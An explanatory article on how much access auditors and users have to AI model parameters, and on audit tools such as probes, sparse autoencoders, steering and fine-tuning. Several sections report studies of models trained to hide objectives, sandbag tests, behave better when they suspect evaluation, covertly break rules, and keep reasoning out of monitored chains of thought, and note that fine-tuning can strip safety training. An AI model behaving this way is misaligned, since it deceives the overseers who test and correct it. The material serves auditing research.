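# Tiered access to AI model parameters: what auditors and users can see, change and verify

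## What are a model's parameters, and who may see or change them?

Tiered access to AI model parameters means letting different parties see, run or alter an AI model to different degrees. A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has many billions of them. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep the parameters of their best models to themselves. Members of the public send questions and get answers, and some business customers can adjust a private version of a model. A few outside auditors, who examine a model or check the developer's claims about it, see somewhat more, and certain employees can see and change everything. Other developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish parameters for anyone to download.

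### One request, step by step

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot on a model that it rents from an AI company, and a customer asks whether she can repay her loan early. The bank's software puts a system prompt in front of her question before sending it to the model. This prompt is a set of standing instructions, normally hidden from the customer, which might tell the model to be polite and to mention the bank's own products. An input filter, often a smaller model, may also check the text and block it.

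The software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Those numbers go through a stack of layers, each of which combines them with parameters and passes the results on. For example, a single unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and 1 computes 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 4. The weights are parameters, and they stay the same whatever the customer asks. The 4 is an activation, an intermediate number computed for this particular input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an image model, early layers may pick out edges and simple shapes while deeper ones pick out faces or objects. Nobody programs these features by hand. Activations interest auditors because they can carry information that never appears in the answer.

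The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If only three tokens were possible and their logits were 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks a token, usually at random, weighted by these probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. The customer sees only the tokens picked, so they can't tell whether a "yes" had a probability of 51% or 99%.

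Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The company may show, summarise or withhold this text. It is output, produced token by token like the answer, rather than a view of the model's internals, and it may not match the computation that led to the answer.

Finally, an output filter may check the reply. By then the customer has dealt with much more than a set of parameters. Bengio and colleagues distinguish models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The served model is the complete system that answers a request, including its parameters, hidden instructions, filters and the routing that decides which model handles what. The bank can rewrite its system prompt in a minute and get quite different answers without changing any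 parameters.

### How the numbers change

Training begins with parameters that are more or less random. The training software runs an example through the model and measures the error as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Every parameter moves a small step the other way:

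new value = old value − step size × gradient

The unit above gave 4. If the right answer was 3 and the loss is the squared error, the gradients for its two weights are 4 and 6. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.46 and 0.94, and the output falls to 3.74. Training a language model repeats this adjustment across billions of parameters and trillions of words. Auditors can also calculate gradients for the input instead of the parameters, to find which change to a prompt would do most to bring out a forbidden answer.

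According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's parameters, typically on far less data. A hospital group might fine-tune a general model on radiology images. The same procedure can undo safety training, because it works the same way whatever the examples teach. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment, and a developer accumulates many for a single named product.

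### Four rights

Access to a model covers at least four separate rights: to query the model, to observe its internals as it runs, to hold a copy of its parameters, and to modify them.

A fine-tuning customer can change a model's parameters without seeing or possessing them. The customer uploads examples, the AI company runs the training on its own servers, and the customer then queries the resulting model. The customer also depends on the company to keep the service and the tuned model available. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, according to a notice that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, and the models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

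An auditor can also analyze a model without being able to copy its parameters. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this "de facto white-box" access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With this access, the auditor can indirectly run any analysis on the model, including analyses that use its activations and gradients.

In practice, holding a copy brings the other three rights with it. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, record every activation, fine-tune it and leave off the filters. A licence may forbid some of this, but the file does not prevent it. Developers therefore restrict copying most tightly, but copying is not sharply separate from other kinds of access. Casper and colleagues point out that handing over a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much risk, while certain products of weights and activations might let a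 recipient reconstruct the parameters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture.

The table shows who usually has which right. It describes closed models unless a row says otherwise. The entries for outsiders are based on January 2026 accounts by Charnock and colleagues and by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*). Individual arrangements vary a lot.

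| Party | Query | Observe internals | Hold a copy | Modify parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | Yes, through an app or a programming interface | No, apart from any reasoning the company displays | No | No |
| Fine-tuning customers | Yes | Little beyond some output probabilities | No | Yes, on a private version and within the company's limits |
| Users of open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on their own copy |
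| Outside researchers | Yes, mostly on public terms | Rarely | No | Only where the company sells fine-tuning |
| Auditors | Yes, sometimes before release and with safeguards reduced | Sometimes the reasoning, rarely anything deeper | No | Seldom |
| Government institutes | Yes, in some cases before release | Sometimes the reasoning and the scores of safety filters | No | Seldom |
| Employees with clearance | Yes | Yes | Yes, on company machines | Yes |

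The institutes are mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic have let both test several versions of their safety filters and have given them details of how the filters work. The researchers' row understates what academics can do, since they can examine and change every parameter of an open-weight model, though not of the closed models that most people use. Internal teams, in the bottom row, have the deepest technical access, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often come across behaviour that controlled testing misses.

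### Open and closed weights

Open-weight models differ from closed-weight models in that outsiders may hold a copy of the parameters. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale with several levels of access within each group. The closed levels start with models outsiders cannot use at all, such as Google's Flamingo, followed by models available only inside one application, models that other software can call, and models that customers can fine-tune through the company. The open levels start with downloadable weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, followed by releases that add the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

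Most developers who publish a model's weights keep back the training code and data, so "open-weight" does not mean "open source", though the terms are often used as synonyms. Meta releases its Llama models under restrictive licence terms, with code for running them but not for training them. Someone who downloads such a model can inspect every parameter but has no record of how training produced the values.

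Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. A company can correct a closed model for all its users at once, or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them or make anyone install a fix, and whoever hosts a copy decides whether to use filters that run outside the model. It is still unsettled who is responsible for altered copies, and the question matters now because open models are capable. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months.

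Closed weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

### Black, grey and white boxes

The terms now used for auditors' access come largely from Casper and colleagues, who took "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from security and software testing and applied them to AI audits. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and analyse outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internals, such as output probabilities or some activations, and the amount varies widely. White-box access is full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Casper and colleagues also added their own category, outside-the-box access, which covers material about the model: training data, source code,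 documentation, deployment details and the developer's internal test results.

The scheme is useful because it shows which techniques each kind of access permits. Queries are enough for running test questions or searching by hand for prompts that defeat the safeguards. Probabilities let an auditor guide that search. Access to gradients allows gradient-based searches, while studying what a model represents internally requires its activations and weights. In Casper and colleagues' chart of techniques, full and de facto white-box access differ in only one row, the copying of parameters, so an auditor could in principle do all the same tests without ever holding the model. Judging whether the deeper techniques find enough to be worth the trouble requires evidence beyond these categories.

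Later writers have kept these terms but disagree about what each one covers. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box if the auditor only supplies the data and white-box if the auditor also defines the loss. Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. Charnock and colleagues class visible reasoning as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues are also inconsistent about training data, which they put under white-box access in their glossary and under outside-the-box access in a table. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, differs most from the others. It defines grey-box access as having the logs, system prompts and records of the tools a system used, with no view of the model's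 internals.

Saying that an audit had "grey-box access" conveys very little. The term is best read here as black-box access plus limited access to the model's internals, which may include restricted fine-tuning, but readers of an actual audit should look for the list of what the auditor could do.

### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues separated three things that the colour labels do not distinguish: what the evaluator can do to the model, what the evaluator learns about it, and how long the evaluator has. They then combined these into three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

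| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 adds | Access Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, checkpoints, versions without safety training, reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, output probabilities, filter responses | Full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss, direct access to filters |
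| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, assertions about internal tests, safeguards and their measured performance | Tool and run-time settings, description of internal test methods | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
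| Might suit | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that hinge on the result |

The levels are meant to match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the code is loosely worded and the mapping is the paper's own interpretation.

Separating the dimensions is an improvement. An evaluator who has gradients but only three days will not get far. One who has a month and the whole training set, but no access to the model's internals, may still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). Charnock and colleagues conclude that the dimensions do not appear to substitute for one another, although more of one can partly offset a shortage of another. For example, access to output probabilities saves time because it gives steadier estimates from fewer samples.

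The labels can be misleading. Level 1 is described as providing "minimal" information, but it includes performance figures for safety filters, which the paper's own scale rates as "substantial" information. Level 1 also exceeds the access evaluators usually had. Brundage and colleagues, writing in the same month, found that evaluators seldom saw a model's reasoning and rarely had more than a few weeks, often only days. Level 3 was even further from usual practice, as Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

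### Seeing and checking

Transparency is about what a party can see, while auditability is about whether a party can check a claim, which always depends on who is checking. The two are easy to confuse because publishing something seems to invite people to check it.

On May 14, 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, said the change had bypassed its review process, as reported in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). xAI responded by publishing the prompts, and it promised to update them regularly, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). xAI was unusually open by this measure, since the institute found no such disclosure at that point from OpenAI or Google DeepMind for their leading systems.

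Then in July Grok began producing antisemitic posts. xAI blamed wording in the system prompt, including a line telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this text appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison urged it to automate the process. Automation would presumably keep the copy more up to date, but readers still couldn't confirm that it matched the prompt in the running system. The July discrepancy came to light only because xAI quoted the missing line.

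METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed an unredacted safety document and then stated publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. This meant that a party outside the company had checked a claim about passages the public could not see. Brundage and colleagues want much more of this kind of review, arguing that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. However, the public then has to trust the reviewer instead of the company.

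DeepSeek's models have open weights, so anyone can download one, test that copy in any way they like and choose its system prompt. Customers of DeepSeek's own hosted service still know less about the setup they are using, because the company does not disclose its system prompt there.

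## What can an auditor learn from the parameters that a user cannot?

A user can learn about a model only by prompting it, which works badly if someone has trained the model to hide a behaviour. The user may never find the prompt that triggers the behaviour, and asking about it may produce a false denial. An auditor with access to the parameters can also inspect the model's intermediate computations, alter them to see whether the answer changes, and retrain the model to see what else it can do.

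How much auditors gain from access to the parameters is less certain than its advocates tend to suggest. Retraining appears to be very effective at revealing hidden abilities. Tools for reading activations have had less consistent results, and in one large comparison they performed worse than clever prompting. The case for these tools is stronger when a model can detect that it is being tested.

### Reading and altering a model's internals

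The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Suppose an auditor wants to know when a model is being deceptive. She runs it on texts in which a character lies and on similar texts in which the character is honest, and at one layer she records the activations for each text, a list of numbers h. She then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

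s = w · h + b

comes out high for the lies and low for the rest. If an activation had only two numbers, w were (2, −1) and b were 0, then an activation of (3, 1) would score 5 and one of (1, 3) would score −1. Finally she picks a threshold by checking how high the scores run on harmless text. From then on she can score any new answer at almost no cost.

A high probe score means only that the new activation resembles the lying examples along one direction. The lying and honest examples may also have differed in tone or grammar, and the probe picks up whatever separated them. Even a probe that tracks deception shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it to produce the answer.

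Probes also find only what their builders thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder can turn up things nobody asked about. It is a separate network that researchers train on a great many activations from the model, and it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

The directions d and the constant c are the same for every input, while the strengths f vary. Training penalises both errors in the sum and the use of many directions at once, so most strengths are zero for any given input. Researchers call each direction a feature. To label one, a person or another AI model reads the passages where its strength is highest and guesses what they have in common. The label is therefore a hypothesis based on those passages, and a feature labelled "deception" might respond just as strongly to spy novels. The dictionary can also have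 unpredictable gaps (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*), so a missing feature is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Activations can contain information that a model leaves out of its answer. In one experiment in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model refused to reveal a person's gender, but its activations during the refusal carried a strong signal for "female".

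Steering goes a step further and tests whether a direction matters. The auditor takes the average activation on one kind of prompt, subtracts the average on a contrasting kind, and gets a direction v. She then adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

new h = h + αv

An auditor of a model that screens job applicants could push its activations along a direction for gender and see whether its recommendations change. If they change in the expected way, the direction has some causal influence on them. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) presents a bias audit built on such interventions. The audit often indicated substantial bias where ordinary input-output tests showed little. A different set of prompt changes then exposed the same risk, so a user could in principle have found that bias from outside, though the internal method indicated it first.

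Gradients help an auditor search for prompts that make the model fail. Because a prompt consists of whole tokens, she can't adjust it in tiny steps as training adjusts parameters, but she can use the gradient for the input to shortlist promising replacement tokens. She tries them, keeps the best and repeats. Without gradients she would have to pick replacements from the whole vocabulary with little guidance. Finding a prompt that works proves that the model can fail, since anyone can run it again, but finding none is much weaker evidence that none exists. Some of the prompts that work are also gibberish that no customer would type.

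Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but does not display, either because safety training suppressed them or because somebody trained the model to fail. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model on a few correct answers and tests it again. If its score jumps after a single example, the model probably already had the ability, because one example is too little to teach a subject.

With two checkpoints, an auditor can run the same texts through both, subtract one set of activations from the other and examine the difference with the tools above. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent used this method to compare models before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. The method requires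 both checkpoints, and only the developer of a closed model has the older one.

### The game with the hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether human auditors could discover the motive behind a model's odd behaviour, which was to get high scores from the reward model. A reward model is a second model that developers commonly use to score answers during training, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learned from text that included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford, listing 52 preferences that all reward models share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as a preference against telling people to see a doctor. In the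 second stage, the model was trained to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that it was doing so.

Three of the four teams found it. Those three had the model's parameters and its training data. The fourth had neither, only black-box access through a programming interface.

This result is weak evidence for white-box access, though people often cite it in favour, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the parameters, and the data may have mattered more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier success at the task "crucially relied on training data access". Some of the evidence comes from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), in which researchers gave the game to AI agents. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved it 13% of the time, and 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their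 findings. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the fake Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may have worked largely as an indirect way to search for incriminating documents. If so, the agents used a white-box tool to reach what auditors call outside-the-box evidence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, to test whether an auditor could find the motive without seeing the training data. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short text that people can read, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that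 an AI auditor with this tool and no training data uncovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't help because they showed features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

An auditor that fails in more than five runs out of six is far from dependable, but it sometimes found something that had been almost impossible to find before. When the agent could search the first-stage training text, which contained the fake documents, searching worked well by itself and the new tool added nothing. Oddly, agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents with only the first-stage text, because they assumed the fault lay in the later stages and mostly looked there.

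The explanations this tool produces can also be wrong, and some mention phrases that appear nowhere in the text the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims recurring over several neighbouring tokens were more often true. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, because there is no comparable way to check claims about the model's reasoning. Results also depend on the layer examined. The tool detected references to reward models just before the model's midpoint but not two-thirds of the way through.

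Such output is best used as a lead. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the tool's explanations suggested that the model persistently treated the user as really being a Russian speaker. Researchers then confirmed the lead independently of the tool by searching the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with replies still in the original language.

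The researchers also ran a causal test in which a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the explanation of one activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change to the activations had less effect. This is better evidence than any label because it shows that the representation influenced the answer, at least in this toy case.

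### AuditBench and the limits of internal tools

Testing one model with one hidden behaviour cannot show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models, combining 14 hidden behaviours with four ways of training. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations, and all were then trained, in a weaker or a stronger form, not to reveal it.

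The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, which is a lenient standard. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools were black-box, meaning they needed no view of the model's internals. One fed the model raw text without chat formatting and let it continue. Another had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and a third supplied the first words of its reply. These tools did not raise the average success rate when the agent had to devise the inputs itself. When a helper model wrote many varied inputs for it, the success rates rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. These tools need more control over the input than most users have, and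 Sheshadri and colleagues treat only the plain chat functions as equivalent to a chat interface.

Internal tools helped on the easiest models and hurt on the harder ones:

| What the test model learned from | Training against confession | Effect of adding an internal tool (average of five) | Raw-text continuation with a helper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about the behaviour | Weaker | Success up from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% success |
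| Example conversations | Weaker | Roughly none, at about 34% | A modest gain |
| Documents about the behaviour | Stronger | Down 3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points | At most 2.1 points above chat |

The averages hide some cases where internal tools helped. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the chat-only agent noticed in 1 run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder it noticed in 8, after features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. It noticed in 14 with another internal tool, which answers questions about activations in words, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools. No internal tool helped with a model that gave Anthropic researchers only praise. The agent discovered this behaviour by having the model write users' messages, because many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic.

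Steering towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%. The steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued. In other cases, a tool found the evidence but the agent didn't use it. For example, in a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder identified features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

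Access to internals does not automatically make an audit better, but it may still be useful. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may make better use of raw tools. The black-box methods also looked worthless until someone built the helper around them.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a doubt that applies to every test of this kind. The researchers planted these behaviours with narrow fine-tuning, and nobody knows whether a tool that finds planted behaviour will also find behaviour that arises by itself. The tests could favour tools that read the model's internals, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually readable traces in activations.

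Prompting is much less effective when a model conceals its behaviour well. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human and an automated agent worked together to audit five models. They identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques never detected models' trained loyalty to a particular party until the auditors knew which party it was.

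### Finding abilities that a model conceals

Auditors also need to know whether a model is hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities could be released with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which a red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless decoys with distracting habits such as using double negatives. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

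The contest had two phases with different access. In the first, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying deception probes, but could not use training or gradients. It classified one model out of five correctly. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the researchers' forum post, reports that the team was more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging. The team gave one real sandbagger only a 25% chance of sandbagging and called it "the only model that should be deployed". That model had learned to closely imitate a weaker model's outputs, including their probabilities, so its answers looked like those of a model with limited ability.

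Probes did better than any method based on outputs, but still not well enough. They correctly gave high scores to one sandbagging model across several tests. But they also gave high scores to the decoys' double negatives, as one would expect of a classifier that responds to whatever separated its training examples. On another model they failed entirely. The researchers' post reports that this model's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging, or even when a prompt told it to sandbag. The blue team had trouble deciding which scores to believe, and so would a real auditor, who wouldn't know which models were sandbagging.

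In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test in question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Demonstrations from other tests did not work. The team identified the sandbagger it had missed, but its total rose only to two out of five, because training also improved some harmless models, which made a jump in score ambiguous.

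An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can accept that ambiguity, because she needs the score after fine-tuning more than the reason the earlier score was low. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without having been trained to. With ten test models and one blue team, they could not estimate detection rates. Still, the most useful method in this contest required the right to modify the parameters but not the ability to interpret them.

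### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. If a model behaves well in a behavioural test because it has noticed the test, the result gives little evidence about how it will behave with customers. An auditor could try to make tests more realistic, but she would then need a way to tell whether she had succeeded.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for access to internals on these grounds. Apollo tests models for developers before release, so it would benefit from the access it asks for, but its figures are worth taking seriously. Some come from a joint project with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the reasoning that the model o3 wrote before acting. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule,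 rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Suspecting a test therefore made o3 behave better. To run this experiment, a researcher must be able to read and rewrite the model's reasoning, which ordinary queries don't allow, but doesn't need access to its activations.

Activations can show that a model recognises a test even when it writes nothing about it. Apollo cites measurements of this from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic reported the model's test results. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on the card, gives the full breakdown by turns in an automated behavioural audit. The model showed no awareness in 83.0% of turns and something unclear in 9.4%. Awareness appeared only in the activations in 6.5%, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. An auditor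 reading only the text would have caught awareness in 1.1% of turns and missed it in about six times as many.

That ratio depends on the accuracy of the tools used to measure it, which were probes and a model that puts activations into words. Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test, so researchers have to check the tools indirectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked natural language autoencoders on Opus 4.6 by making changes that should make awareness more or less likely. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged in all eleven tests. Steering the model towards or away from awareness moved the measurement in the expected direction. Among 50 internal coding sessions that were not tests, the tool flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

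These checks support the measurement as a relative one, not as a calibrated probability. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of them showed signs of awareness. A different rule would have produced different percentages. By this rule, Anthropic found awareness in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned it, on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. In a test involving blackmail, the tool found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because the 50 tokens mostly missed the short passage where the model expressed it. These percentages can't be compared with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, which counts turns and comes from other tools, but both sets of results indicate that reading the output misses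 a good deal of awareness.

An auditor can also suppress the directions associated with evaluation awareness, but only with access to the model's activations. Apollo Research notes that when Anthropic did this in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour became somewhat more frequent. Any disturbance to the model could cause some of that increase, so an auditor should run the same test with random directions for comparison, which requires the same access.

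The issue persists in later models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was still significant and not always verbalised. In November the forum writer peralice (2026) added a line to the start of a task designed to tempt models into cheating, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* reports that Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the chart covers a single environment. Any customer could run this experiment, but it is much harder to convince a suspicious model through a prompt that it isn't being tested.

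For now, auditors without access to a model's internals rely mainly on its visible reasoning, which is becoming worse evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that allow people to oversee models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives figures from the work in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions, so the result shows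 that models can do it, but not how often they do it in real use.

OpenAI concludes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Base models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it out, and reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes.

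Apollo argues that activations are more robust evidence than a model's text, because training suppresses what a model writes more easily than what it represents. That is plausible, but the sandbagging contest showed that a determined red team can confuse probes without erasing anything. AISI also warned in May 2026 that interpretable internal representations, like reasoning in text, depend on how today's systems are built and may not survive as developers change their methods.

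## How much access does an audit need?

Companies resist giving auditors deep access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. An auditor without it might still manage by asking the model more questions or using more computing power to analyse the answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested when this works by varying access, the number of questions and computing power separately. Earlier comparisons, such as the game with the hidden objective, often changed several things at once.

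The access an audit needed depended on the task. Seeing inside the model helped very little when an auditor was comparing approval rates for two groups, but an auditor trying to catch a developer who swapped answers could do nothing without it. A small amount of internal access gave most of the benefit in detecting lies, but only lies of a familiar kind.

### Trading access for queries

The auditor in these experiments is a small neural network, which Goyal and colleagues call a probe. Unlike the probes described earlier, it doesn't have to read activations. It takes whatever the auditor is allowed to see, which could be just the model's answers, and returns an estimate or a verdict. The researchers pick a question whose answer they know, train a new probe for every combination of access, number of queries and probe size, and score each probe on cases left out of its training. They run each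 combination 64 times with different random seeds.

At the lowest level of access, an auditor sees only the model's answer. The next level adds the score or probabilities behind the answer, and further levels add hidden layers (those between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output.

The scores can then go on a chart with level curves, which, like contour lines on a map, join combinations of query count and access depth that score equally well. Suppose an auditor makes the same average error with 100 queries and no access to internals as with 20 queries and access to one hidden layer. Both combinations lie on the same curve, so a company that refuses to open its model could offer 80 more queries instead. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, deeper access does not reduce the auditor's error.

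Only a researcher can draw such a chart, because it requires every level of access and the true answers. A working auditor would have to rely on a chart made for a similar task.

### Comparing approval rates

Suppose a bank's model approves 50% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. The auditor doesn't know these rates, so she submits n applications from each group and subtracts one approval rate from the other. The standard error of her estimate, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

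√(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.4 × 0.6 / n) = 0.7 / √n

With 50 applications per group, the standard error is about 0.10, as large as the gap itself, so the auditor could easily find no gap or one twice the true size. With 5,000 per group, it is about 0.01, and she can be fairly sure that the gap is between 8 and 12 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the model's internals because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs. To measure it more precisely, she needs only more outputs.

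Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, pushing some towards large gaps between two groups and others towards small ones. The probe estimated each model's gap from 4 to 100 queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, adding queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Making the probe larger cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

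The benefit of extra queries is statistically expected. The benefit of computing power comes partly from the experiment's set-up, because an auditor can subtract two averages on paper, whereas the probe had to learn to do something equivalent from examples. In the main version, 100 queries gave the probe an input of 5,450 numbers, and the smallest probes had only one unit in each layer.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) proves that estimating an average to within a margin g generally takes on the order of 1/g² fresh samples. Ten times the precision therefore requires a hundred times the data, and help from the company cannot change that as long as the samples have to come from the real world.

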